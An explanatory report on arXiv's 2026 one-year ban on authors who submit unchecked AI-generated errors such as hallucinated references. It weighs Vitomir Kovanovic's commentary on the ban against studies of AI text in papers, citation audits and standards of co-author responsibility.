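# Vitomir Kovanovic's argument about arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI errors

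## arXiv and the penalty it announced on 14 May 2026

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several neighbouring fields post their papers for anyone to read. It opened in August 1991, spent 25 years at Cornell University, and became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 2026. It holds more than three million papers. Most of them are preprints, meaning research papers that their authors make public before peer review. Peer review is the reading and criticism of a paper by other experts before a journal or conference accepts it.

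On 14 May 2026 the chair of arXiv's computer science section announced a penalty for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. They are banned from submitting for a year, and anything they submit afterwards is subject to a peer-review condition. The penalty's severity depends on how much being on arXiv matters to a researcher, and its fairness depends on exactly what triggers it.

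### Preprints, moderation and peer review

Peer review usually takes months, while a preprint reaches readers within days, and whole disciplines have adapted to this difference. Researchers in many fields of mathematics and physics post almost all their papers on arXiv before a journal publishes them, according to Cernipedia, a wiki kept at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In machine learning, the journal version matters even less. The Next Web, a technology news site, says that people in the field read, cite and build on arXiv papers long before formal publication, and that some of those papers are never formally published.

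The date on a preprint is public evidence of who had a result first. A doctoral student who finishes a paper in summer can show it to employers in autumn, while a journal is still looking for reviewers. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that arXiv is arguably taking over the role of competitive journals and conferences in computer science and AI, so that a complete paper on arXiv "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment". A banned author can still send work to journals and put it on a personal website, but loses access to the place where colleagues look first.

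arXiv has that status even though it vouches for little about the papers it hosts. A peer reviewer reads a paper closely, asks whether the methods are sound and the evidence supports the conclusions, and writes a report to which the authors must respond. arXiv instead moderates submissions, screening them with software, staff and volunteer experts who hold the highest degree in their field. The volunteers ask whether a submission is a proper piece of scholarship, whether it would interest the researchers it addresses, and whether it is in the right subject category. They can move it to another category or decline it, but they don't tell authors how to improve it. When a paper passes, the moderators have judged it worth circulating, but nobody has certified that it is correct.

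arXiv moderates papers mostly before they appear, which makes sense because a paper becomes part of the permanent scholarly record once arXiv announces it. After that, arXiv can mark the paper as withdrawn or attach a note of concern, but it considers removing it entirely only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work. An error that moderators miss is therefore likely to remain available to anyone searching the literature.

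### How a language model invents a reference

The dispute centres on hallucinated references, which are citations that a large language model (LLM) has invented to works that do not exist. LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* traces the fault to that design. Developers train a model on trillions of words, cut into small units called tokens. The model represents each token as a point in a space with many dimensions, and words that tend to occur together end up close to one another, with "dog" near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur". During training, the model predicts sequences of words, and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of its internal numbers. In use, the model builds its answer one token at a time, choosing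 a likely continuation of all the text so far.

A chatbot that writes by predicting likely next tokens can easily produce a convincing false reference, because references follow a regular pattern. If a researcher asks for a source on fatigue among night-shift nurses, a likely first token is the surname of someone who writes about nursing or sleep. Then come a recent year, a title made of words from the question, a journal that prints such studies, and a volume number that fits the year. Every part is plausible and several may be real, but the whole reference matches no publication. The model does not consult a catalogue at any step. For a famous paper, which thousands of other papers cite in the same form, the most likely continuation is usually the correct one. Errors arise with obscure works, which appear too rarely in the training data for the model to reproduce any single reference, so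 it blends several.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026), Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others measured how often hallucinated references reach the literature by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated references. These references disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, as one would expect if models tend to produce the names that appear most often in their training data. The team also found that preprint moderation and journal publication each catch only a fraction of hallucinated references.

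AI tools invent references at different rates. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, distinguishes chatbots that answer from memory from academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind. A search tool first retrieves real papers from an index and labels each one. The model then drafts an answer in which it may cite only those labels. Finally, an ordinary program, not a language model, checks every label in the draft against the retrieved list and sends the draft back if one does not match. In a small, informal test, Tay examined 100 references from two of these tools and found no invented works. Developers have also added checks to general chatbots, and hallucination rates have dropped for some of them. An author who submits a hallucinated reference in 2026 has therefore usually neither used a search tool nor checked the output.

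Two other faults resemble hallucinated references. A bibliography may list a real paper with the wrong year or a garbled title, often because a database holds a faulty record. An author may also cite a real paper for a claim it does not support. This second fault can do more harm to a reader than a nonexistent source, because a reader who looks up the paper will find it and may not check whether it supports the claim. It is also much harder to prove that the author never checked the paper, and Dietterich's examples of proof do not include this kind of error.

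### arXiv's rules before May 2026

arXiv settled the question of responsibility early. On 31 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it published a policy on AI language tools, which UKSG (2023), a British association of librarians and publishers, reprinted in full. arXiv's leaders had been asking whether a chatbot could be an author. They decided that it could not, because a program can neither take responsibility for a paper nor agree to arXiv's terms. The policy has three parts. Authors must report any significant use of text-generating AI, as they would report other sophisticated tools or instruments. They may not list such a tool as an author. And by signing a paper "they each individually take full responsibility for all its contents", however those contents came about. The policy expressly covers plagiarised passages, mistakes and incorrect references that an AI tool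 has produced.

This rule assigned blame but set no specific penalty. Meanwhile, submissions grew. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, reported that arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025 and that the share it rejects had risen steeply since 2023. Most of the surge came from new submitters, not from long-standing contributors submitting more.

arXiv's next step was aimed at a kind of paper. In *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice of 31 October 2025 on its blog, it told computer scientists that it would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article, or survey, summarises the existing research on a topic; a position paper argues for an opinion. An LLM can turn out either without any experiment having taken place. 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted arXiv's explanation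 that it now received hundreds of review articles a month and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented the step as stricter enforcement. It had never officially promised to take such papers, and had accepted some at its discretion when they came from known researchers and were of real interest. Ordinary research papers in computer science remained free of any peer-review condition, a point that some press reports got wrong and that 404 Media had to correct in its own story.

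arXiv offered no figures to support its decision to target reviews. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) supplied some, using two methods for detecting AI-written text. It found that LLM-generated text had increased substantially in both reviews and other papers, and was more common in reviews, as arXiv had said. But reviews are a small share of arXiv's submissions, and LLM-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered LLM-generated reviews by almost six to one. The effect on subfields was also uneven, with Computers & Society standing to lose as much as half its papers. Detection of this kind is imperfect, and AI-written text is not necessarily bad work. Still, the ratio is high enough to allow for considerable detection error, and it implies that a rule about genres could not reach most of the AI text on arXiv.

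Until January 2026, a newcomer to arXiv could submit with just an email address from a university or similar institution. Since 21 January, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, as Jones (2026) reported for the journal *Science*. People who have already posted in that section are exempt. Endorsers must know the person or look at the paper, and confirm that it belongs in the subject area, but they do not review it. The Amsterdam astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was made because fraudulent submissions were rising and AI had generated a large fraction of them (Library Learning Space, 2026). He hoped to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from "sending some rubbish to arXiv".

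Endorsement screens newcomers. It does not stop an established researcher who pastes in a chatbot's bibliography, or a newcomer who has found a willing endorser. By the spring of 2026, arXiv had a rule that made every author accountable, a peer-review requirement for two types of paper in one discipline, and an endorsement requirement for newcomers. Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time that March.

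### What Dietterich announced

Thomas Dietterich chairs arXiv's computer science section and is an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who works on machine learning. He announced the penalty in five short posts on X on the evening of 14 May (Dietterich, 2026). The posts form an argument that depends on their order.

Dietterich began by restating, almost word for word, the 2023 responsibility rule, which makes each author responsible for everything in the paper, including any errors, plagiarism or incorrect references an AI tool introduced. According to the third post, arXiv acts when it finds "incontrovertible evidence" in a paper that its authors never checked what an LLM had written for them. In that case, Dietterich wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The fourth post gave the penalty, and the last gave examples of such evidence.

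Some news reports conflated the responsibility rule with the condition for a ban. heise online, a German technology news site, listed errors, biased content and inappropriate language among the violations that arXiv can punish, and Times Higher Education gave a similar account. In the thread, that list describes what authors are responsible for, while a ban requires proof that they did not check the LLM's output. An author who works through an LLM's draft line by line and overlooks a subtle mistake is responsible for it but, on the thread's wording, would not be banned for it.

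Some errors, such as hallucinated references, are so easy to spot that checking would have removed them. If one is still there, the authors did not check the text that contains it. But a paper also contains measurements, derivations and summaries of other work, which readers can verify only with great effort or not at all. Readers normally accept these because they assume the authors took care, and proof of carelessness elsewhere in the paper removes the grounds for that assumption. This is why arXiv does not treat a hallucinated reference as a small slip to correct in the next version.

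Dietterich named three sorts of evidence, and they are not equally strong:

- A remark from the chatbot, left standing in the text. Dietterich's example ends with the question "would you like me to make any changes?" Anyone who read the page would have deleted it.
- Placeholder data. Here the example is a table whose numbers are only illustrative, with a note telling the author to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". This is the gravest case, because a reader who missed the note would take invented figures for results.
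- Hallucinated references. These look like any other line in a bibliography, so an author could read the whole paper attentively and notice nothing. The fault comes to light only when someone looks the work up.

The Next Web wrote that all of these are signs that the author did not read the paper. That is fair for leftover remarks and placeholder tables, but a hallucinated reference shows only that the author cited a work without opening it, a bad habit that predates chatbots. It may not even prove that the author used an LLM, since a person can copy a nonexistent reference from somebody else's bibliography. It is also unclear from the thread whether one invented reference among eighty is enough for the penalty, or how a moderator should tell an invented work from a real one with a badly damaged title. These gaps matter because hallucinated references are the easiest evidence to look for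 with software, which can search for each cited work in bibliographic databases.

The penalty has two stages. The author is first banned from submitting to arXiv for one year. After that, any further submission "must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue". The venue can be a conference or a journal, which is important in computer science, where conferences publish much of the leading work. This condition removes arXiv's main benefit, because the author must wait through the months of review that a preprint normally lets authors skip. Under a rule of October 2025, arXiv already required prior acceptance for surveys and position papers in computer science. The penalty extends that requirement to everything a sanctioned author submits, in any field. Dietterich gave no date on which the condition would lapse, although arXiv later described a gentler and more limited route back.

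Dietterich explained the procedure to 404 Media, and Ha (2026), writing for the technology site TechCrunch, summarised it. The rule is "one-strike", so a first offence is enough for a ban, without prior warning. A moderator must flag the problem and document the evidence, and the chair of the relevant section must confirm it before arXiv imposes a penalty. The author may appeal. Papers can come to a moderator's attention through arXiv's detection software, which picks out submissions for closer scrutiny, or through readers' complaints about papers that are already public. The evidence has to be in the paper, where a second person can see it, so a high score from the software does not amount to a violation.

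arXiv does not ban the use of AI. A researcher may have an LLM draft a section, polish the English or help with an analysis, provided that the researcher checks the result and reports any significant use. Even a paper that an LLM wrote almost entirely does not trigger this penalty if its authors have verified it. (Moderators may still decline such a paper on other grounds, such as a lack of originality.) This makes the rule easier to defend than a prohibition would be. Software cannot reliably tell whether a well-edited paragraph began life in a chatbot, whereas anyone can read a leftover remark.

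### The standing of the rule

Tay notes that the penalty was announced in a thread on X rather than on a formal page of the arXiv site, but advises researchers to treat it as real because Dietterich also set out the policy in an interview with *Nature*. As of late November 2026, arXiv's moderation policy still contained the responsibility rule, in nearly the same words as in 2023, but did not mention a one-year ban for breaking it. The Code of Conduct, which Dietterich cited in the first post, provides for "a warning or suspension" and does not specify a length.

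arXiv's position is that it has not made a new rule. Dietterich wrote of having "clarified our penalties", and CERN Courier (2026), which interviewed arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, called the measure a matter of enforcement. There is something to this. Authors have been answerable for AI-generated errors since 2023, the Code of Conduct allows suspension, and the moderation policy lets arXiv require some authors to publish conventionally before they submit. What changed in May was that arXiv joined these powers into a fixed sentence for a first offence. A researcher who had read every published rule with care could have known that a hallucinated reference was a breach, but could not have known that the price was a year.

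Richardson thought that the announcement "undoubtedly follows" from the audit by Yin and colleagues, which had come out six days earlier. The timing is consistent with that, and arXiv's founder helped carry out the audit. Sigurðsson gave CERN Courier a simpler reason. Moderators and software were holding back more and more submissions for review, and arXiv rejected many of them, which put "a major strain on both the staff and the volunteer moderators". Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different tests of success. The ban will relieve the moderators if careless authors stop submitting, but it will keep invented works out of the literature only if someone checks the references.

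Vitomir Kovanovic responded to the announcement on 18 May in *A Key Science Publishing Platform Is Cracking Down on AI Slop* (2026), a short commentary in The Conversation that ScienceAlert republished. Kovanovic is a professor at Adelaide University in Australia and associate director of its Centre for Change and Complexity in Learning. He agrees that reckless use of AI deserves some sanction, but he considers a one-year ban for every author on a paper drastic and proposes that AI systems do more of the checking.

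## The commentary of 18 May 2026 and the evidence it cites

Kovanovic's commentary runs to about 700 words, and its byline lists Adelaide University, not the University of Adelaide. The first half describes a flood of AI-generated writing. The second half judges arXiv's penalty and proposes an alternative. Kovanovic names three studies, all in the first half. He names none to support his objections to the ban or his proposed alternative, which is normal in a short opinion piece but leaves readers to find the evidence themselves.

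### The argument in seven claims

In the order of the text that ScienceAlert republished, the claims are these:

1. AI-generated text is spreading everywhere, including in science. Kovanovic supports this with studies of online articles, of submissions to a management journal and of biomedical papers.
2. Peer review was struggling before AI arrived, because researchers under pressure have little time or reason to do unpaid reviewing, and arXiv lacks even that safeguard. He asserts this without naming a source.
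3. AI-generated text is not a problem in itself. The harm comes from the low-quality work that AI makes easy to produce. He asserts that most researchers would agree, and the management-journal study gives him some support on quality.
4. Banning every author of a paper is out of step with modern research, in which many papers have four or five authors and a few have hundreds. He asserts this and cites no data on team size.
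5. Other bad work, such as discredited theories, poor evidence and illogical arguments, draws no equivalent ban. This too is an assertion.
6. Some sanction for reckless use of AI is a good idea, but the one arXiv chose "seems drastic". This is a judgement about proportion, which no study could settle alone.
7. AI systems can check that every item in a reference list is a real paper, with a human looking at whatever they flag. They can also run quick sense-checks on things like a paper's statistics. He asserts both points and names no tool or test.

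Kovanovic first quotes Dietterich's statement that nothing in an unchecked paper can be trusted, and grants that this "may be true as far as it goes". He therefore accepts, at least provisionally, that one careless error justifies distrusting the whole paper, but he objects to the penalty. He also recognises that arXiv has not prohibited AI. FlowingData (2026), a blog about data, put this more bluntly: "Usage is not banned, but slop is".

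Kovanovic describes arXiv's rules loosely in two places. In his opening sentence, he says the ban applies to papers with errors "clearly generated by artificial intelligence", but Dietterich wrote in his thread that there must be proof that the authors did not check. Kovanovic quotes this condition correctly later on. He also writes that arXiv stopped accepting certain types of articles last year, but it still accepts surveys and position papers that have passed peer review.

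The commentary is tentative. Kovanovic does not ask arXiv to withdraw the rule or suggest that AI should replace human reviewers, and he qualifies his suggestion of automated checking with "perhaps". He also gives no figure for how often hallucinated references occur, although they are his only example of reckless AI use.

### How much text AI now writes

The statement that half of new online articles are "primarily AI-generated" comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract readers through search engines. Its researchers randomly selected 55,400 English-language articles and lists from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Each had at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. The researchers ran each page through three commercial AI detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks),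 classified it as mainly human or mainly AI, and averaged the results. In tests, each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of articles the researchers generated with three recent models.

Kovanovic reports the result correctly, but it does not support his claim that AI text is "on the rise everywhere". The AI share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. It then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), published three days before the commentary, reported this plateau as its main news. Graphite suspects that the share levelled off because publishers found that AI articles did badly in search results. Scientists have different reasons for writing, so neither the surge nor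 the plateau is good evidence about research papers.

For science, Kovanovic relies on an estimate that around 1 in 8 biomedical papers now contain AI-generated text. The estimate comes from *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, a January 2026 preprint by Richard She, a biologist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The study used the AI detector Pangram to check the main text of articles from 13 well-known journals. Pangram scores overlapping stretches of several hundred words, so it can pick out an AI-written passage in an otherwise human-written paper. It flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021 and almost none from 2022 to 2024, but it flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of papers from 2025, or about 1 in 8. Wholly AI-written papers were very rare (6 of 5,077).

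The figure is accurate for those 13 journals, but Kovanovic applies it to "papers in biomedical science", and the sample does not represent the whole field. High-volume journals supplied most of the flagged papers, while *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had very few, so a different mix of journals would have produced a different average. The share also varied by country, at 7.4% for papers from institutions in the United States, 26% for China and 32% for South Korea. This suggests that many authors use AI to write in a second language, which fits Kovanovic's view that AI text is harmless in itself.

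The 1 in 8 figure comes from Richard She's sample of papers, all of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Kovanovic gives the figure just after pointing out that arXiv has no peer review, so a reader could easily take it as a measure of what gets through without review.

Estimates vary with the method used. Kobak and colleagues, whose work Pesquisa FAPESP covered in *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025), looked for words that LLMs overuse and found signs of AI in one in five papers in some fields, including bioinformatics. Word counts can pick up light AI polishing even when no single passage would trigger a detector. But they may become less useful over time, since some of the overused words began to decline in late 2024, possibly because authors had started telling chatbots to avoid them.

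Evidence about arXiv was available when Kovanovic wrote. In their January 2026 preprint on arXiv's review and non-review papers, Antoniak and Yanai Elazar ran Pangram on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers. It flagged 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers from 2025, up from 7.4% and 2.7% in 2023. They estimated that LLMs had generated 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers in 2025.

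Their second method, Alpha, uses the adjectives in a whole group of papers to estimate what share of the group an LLM wrote, without judging each paper individually. For papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, Alpha attributed 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers to LLMs. Antoniak and Elazar removed this bias with a standard correction from epidemiology. If a test flags a share *a* of a group, wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean cases, and misses a share *m* of the real ones, the true share is (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*). A raw estimate of 13.1% for reviews therefore becomes zero. After correction, Alpha's estimates for 2025 were 28.2% of reviews and 18.9% of other papers.

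Abstracts probably overstate how much AI text papers contain. When Antoniak and Elazar ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them again. Some authors evidently let an LLM write the abstract and little else. The results may also understate AI use among all submissions, because the two researchers could study only papers that arXiv had posted. Their requests for data on rejected submissions were unsuccessful. Even if one halves the Pangram percentages, AI text is about as common in arXiv's computer science section as in the biomedical journals. Kovanovic's first claim holds for science, and he could have supported it with figures from arXiv.

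### Whether the work is getting worse

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) address quality in *More Versus Better*, the Organization Science study. As the journal's task force on AI, they had access that outside researchers lack and could examine all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, including those the journal rejected, along with 10,389 reviews. They scored each abstract with Pangram and checked a sample of 230 full manuscripts to confirm that the abstract was a reasonable guide to the rest.

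Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023, and AI-assisted papers accounted for nearly all of the growth. The earlier period includes a full year in which ChatGPT was available, although Gartenberg and colleagues describe it as "before ChatGPT". If AI was already adding submissions in 2023, the 42% figure understates its effect.

Kovanovic summarises the rest as "a drop in quality". The study's abstract refers to writing quality, which is narrower. The main measure was Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives lower scores to texts with longer sentences and words. It does not measure the quality of the research. The average abstract in January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations below the average in January 2021. Abstracts with more AI writing also had more jargon, but they had less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail.

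The decisions of the journal's editors are better evidence, because editors judge the research as well as the prose. These are the outcomes for papers that arrived after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
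| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly did not know which papers an LLM had helped to write. Light use of AI did not hurt authors' chances, and the small advantage in the second row could be chance. Papers with heavy use were rejected more often. These results are good evidence for both halves of Kovanovic's third claim, and better evidence than the readability scores he seems to have had in mind.

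The link between AI writing and rejection does not prove that AI made the papers worse. When the researchers compared submissions by the same author with more and less AI writing, the link was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps authors with weak papers use AI more often and would have been rejected anyway. Kovanovic's claim that AI makes low-quality work easy to produce is compatible with either explanation.

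The sentence he quotes from the study also lists "publish-or-perish incentives" as a cause. Gartenberg and colleagues tested that idea by comparing business schools. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their output in a fixed list of journals, and some schools responded by publishing much more in them. The researchers paired 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar records before the ranking but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions grew more at the schools that had responded more strongly to the ranking. The researchers call their measure of incentives noisy, but the result suggests that a penalty on individual authors leaves one cause of the problem in place.

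The same study partly supports the second claim, for which Kovanovic names no source. Submissions were climbing before ChatGPT, and the journal has since raised its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Kovanovic attributes the strain to reviewers' lack of time and reward, while the editors stress the volume of papers, but the two explanations are compatible. All of this evidence comes from one management journal, and the suggestion that other sciences have the same problems is based largely on conversations with editors elsewhere.

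Kovanovic mentions that the study covered peer reviews but omits what it found about them. More than 30% of the journal's reviews now contain some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that those with more AI writing were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. These findings are a reason for caution about giving AI a larger part in reviewing, but they are no objection to the checks Kovanovic proposes, because looking up references is a much narrower task than reviewing a paper.

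### How often references are hallucinated

Kovanovic calls hallucinated citations "a common problem". He does not cite either of two large audits that had appeared in the eleven days before the commentary, which he could have used to quantify the problem.

The broader one is the audit of 111 million references by Yin and colleagues. A reference that appears in no database may be hallucinated, but it may also be a government report, a garbled title or an obscure book, so they narrowed the candidates in stages. A program first looked up every title in an index built from the research catalogues Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. An LLM then helped remove items that were not academic works, which brought the unmatched share down to 2.33%. Matching again with cleaner titles reduced it to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further. The remaining references were a mixture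 of hallucinations and ordinary errors.

To separate hallucinated references from ordinary errors, Yin and colleagues compared the share of unmatched references over time. Few authors had an LLM to produce references until late 2022, so the unmatched share in those years measures ordinary errors. That share was fairly stable until it began to rise in 2023, and Yin and colleagues count only the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated. For example, if 1.0% of references had been unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025 (made-up numbers), the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

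This design avoids treating every untraceable reference as invented, but it works only for large groups of papers. It cannot show that an LLM produced a particular reference, which a moderator would need to establish before a ban. It also assumes that ordinary errors are as frequent as before. That assumption is plausible because the excess is larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of LLM writing (a correlation of 0.44). If anything, the estimate is probably too low, because the method accepts a title as valid when several papers cite it and so misses hallucinated works that have spread from one bibliography to another.

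By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of the references in arXiv papers, or about 1 in 256. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, 0.27% in the journal articles of PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which serves the social sciences and law. The figure of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 covers all four collections and assumes that the trends up to August continued through December. A minority of these references were in arXiv papers. For August, Yin and colleagues estimated 3,353 on arXiv and 8,140 in PubMed Central.

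The typical affected paper looks ordinary and has only one or two false references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Rates were highest among single authors and small teams and fell sharply as teams grew, so Kovanovic's example of one careless author among hundreds is far from typical. Affected arXiv papers also had less experienced last-named authors, who had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than their counterparts on comparable papers.

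arXiv's moderation removes some of these references, though it was not designed to. Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that moderators had rejected and found a hallucination rate of 2.2% in August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not systematically check bibliographies, so they had presumably turned most of these papers away for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still passed moderation and appeared on the site.

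Peer review does no better at catching hallucinated references. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Kovanovic is right that arXiv lacks the traditional safeguard of peer review, but peer review hardly works against this kind of error.

The other audit, a letter to *The Lancet* titled *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two co-authors, 2026), checked individual references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. It covered the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a catalogue number for biomedical papers. A program compared each cited title with the title registered under its number. Where the two differed, automatic filters and an LLM set aside formatting slips, and the team's software searched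 four databases for the remaining titles. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers.

In 2023, 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was 1 in 458, and from January to mid-February 2026 it reached 1 in 277. The 2026 figure is for biomedical papers, so it is not a rate for arXiv. It is also not comparable with Kovanovic's 1 in 8, which is the share of papers with AI-written passages, whether or not those passages contain mistakes.

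Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated may be real. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. They also could not determine what caused the fabrications, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Some may come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, objected in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

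As on arXiv, most of the affected papers had few false references; 91% contained one or two. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were "likely honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output". arXiv now punishes that failure with a one-year ban. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's authors works.

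Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their results for it differ widely. Papers there have about 51 references each, so at the 0.27% rate that Yin and colleagues estimated for August 2025, 10,000 papers would contain nearly 1,400 hallucinated references. Topaz and colleagues counted 51 such references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year. Much of the gap probably arises because they checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier, so they could count it only if a person or a publisher's software had attached another paper's identifier to it. The 1 in 277 figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

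Neither audit reports what share of computer science papers are affected, although Dietterich's announcement came from that section of arXiv. Tay cites a closer measure, the 2026 study GhostCite, which covered 56,381 papers from leading conferences and journals in AI, machine learning and computer security between 2020 and 2025. It found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of them, with an 80.9% increase in 2025. GhostCite also surveyed 97 researchers, of whom 41.5% said they copied ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them.

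## Whether every co-author should be banned

Kovanovic's strongest objection is that arXiv's penalty falls on people who were not careless themselves. In the text that ScienceAlert republished, he accepts that when researchers worked alone or in groups of two or three, it was reasonable to hold each of them responsible for the whole paper. Now many papers have four or five authors, and some have hundreds, who each work on their own speciality and trust their colleagues to do the same. He writes that "banning the lot seems harsh" if one author out of dozens or hundreds adds a hallucinated reference. For papers with four or five authors, he says only that the penalty may not fit how researchers now work.

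In his thread, Dietterich refers to "the authors" but does not say that arXiv would ban all of them. Timmer (2026), the senior science editor of Ars Technica, reported that it would ban them all, and arXiv's leadership confirmed to the site that the policy was official.

### How large research teams are

Kovanovic's picture of team size is accurate for the natural and medical sciences. According to *Team size matters* (2014), which traces collaboration since 1900, papers with four or five authors made up about 29% of the total in 2011, and papers with six to ten authors another 27%. Papers with 21 or more authors had become over ten times as common since 1980 but were still only 0.5% of the total. In the social sciences and humanities, the most common number of authors was still one.

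Teams are smaller in several fields that arXiv serves. *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports that around 2000, papers averaged 1.99 authors in theoretical high-energy physics, 2.22 in computer science and 3.35 in astrophysics. The average was 8.96 in a database covering all of high-energy physics, because it included experiments whose papers had several hundred authors.

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that the average number of authors on arXiv's mathematics papers fell from 2.33 in September 2025 to 2.09 in September 2026, while the share of papers with a single author rose from 29% to 37%. Single-author papers also became more common in condensed matter physics, but not in experimental particle physics, where large collaborations publish their measurements. Contaldi suspects that AI agents now let one person finish work that used to take several,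 though submission records cannot show who used an agent. Kovanovic's statement that research is "more collaborative than ever before" is doubtful for parts of arXiv in 2026. His objection matters most in experimental physics, astronomy and biology, and does not apply to the growing number of people who publish alone.

### What an author answers for

There are good reasons for arXiv's rule that each author is responsible for the whole paper. Every author can claim the paper as an achievement, and readers usually cannot tell who wrote which part. Co-authors are also best placed to review a draft before it reaches arXiv, and a shared penalty gives each of them a reason to ask whether anyone has checked the references. If arXiv punished only one person, a team could put the blame on its most junior member.

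Published standards of authorship agree that every author has some responsibility for the whole paper, but they describe that responsibility differently. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must contribute substantially to the research, help to draft the paper or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means that if someone questions the accuracy or integrity of any part, every author must make sure that the question is properly investigated and resolved. Authors should also know which colleague is responsible for which part and have confidence in the integrity of their colleagues' work. These standards also apply to members of large groups.

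Under the ICMJE standard, an author whose colleague has added a hallucinated reference must help correct it, but the standard does not imply that every author deserves the same punishment. The Council of Science Editors warns that the ICMJE criteria are "not always practical" as research becomes more complex and draws on more disciplines.

Physicists argued about the same problem after investigators found in 2002 that Jan Hendrik Schön at Bell Labs and Victor Ninov at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had fabricated data. The American Physical Society (APS) responded with its *Supplementary Guidelines on Responsibilities of Coauthors and Collaborators* (2002). These make some co-authors responsible for the entire paper, including those who vouch for the critical data, carry out the analysis, write the manuscript or lead junior colleagues. Co-authors who make specific, limited contributions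 are responsible for those, but may have only limited responsibility for the rest. The guidelines also say that every collaboration should have a process for checking its results, and that every co-author should know about it and have a chance to review the manuscript.

William Brinkman, then APS president, explained the reasoning in Physics Today's *New APS Ethics Guidelines Address Research Misconduct and Professional Responsibilities* (2003). Germany's main research funder, the DFG, held that authors "are always jointly responsible for their content". Brinkman considered this unworkable because scientists often contribute one kind of expertise without taking part in the detailed research. He also thought few people would hold an undergraduate responsible for everything in a paper. James Tsang, who headed the APS panel on public affairs, added that it was still bad practice for every author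 to know only about their own result.

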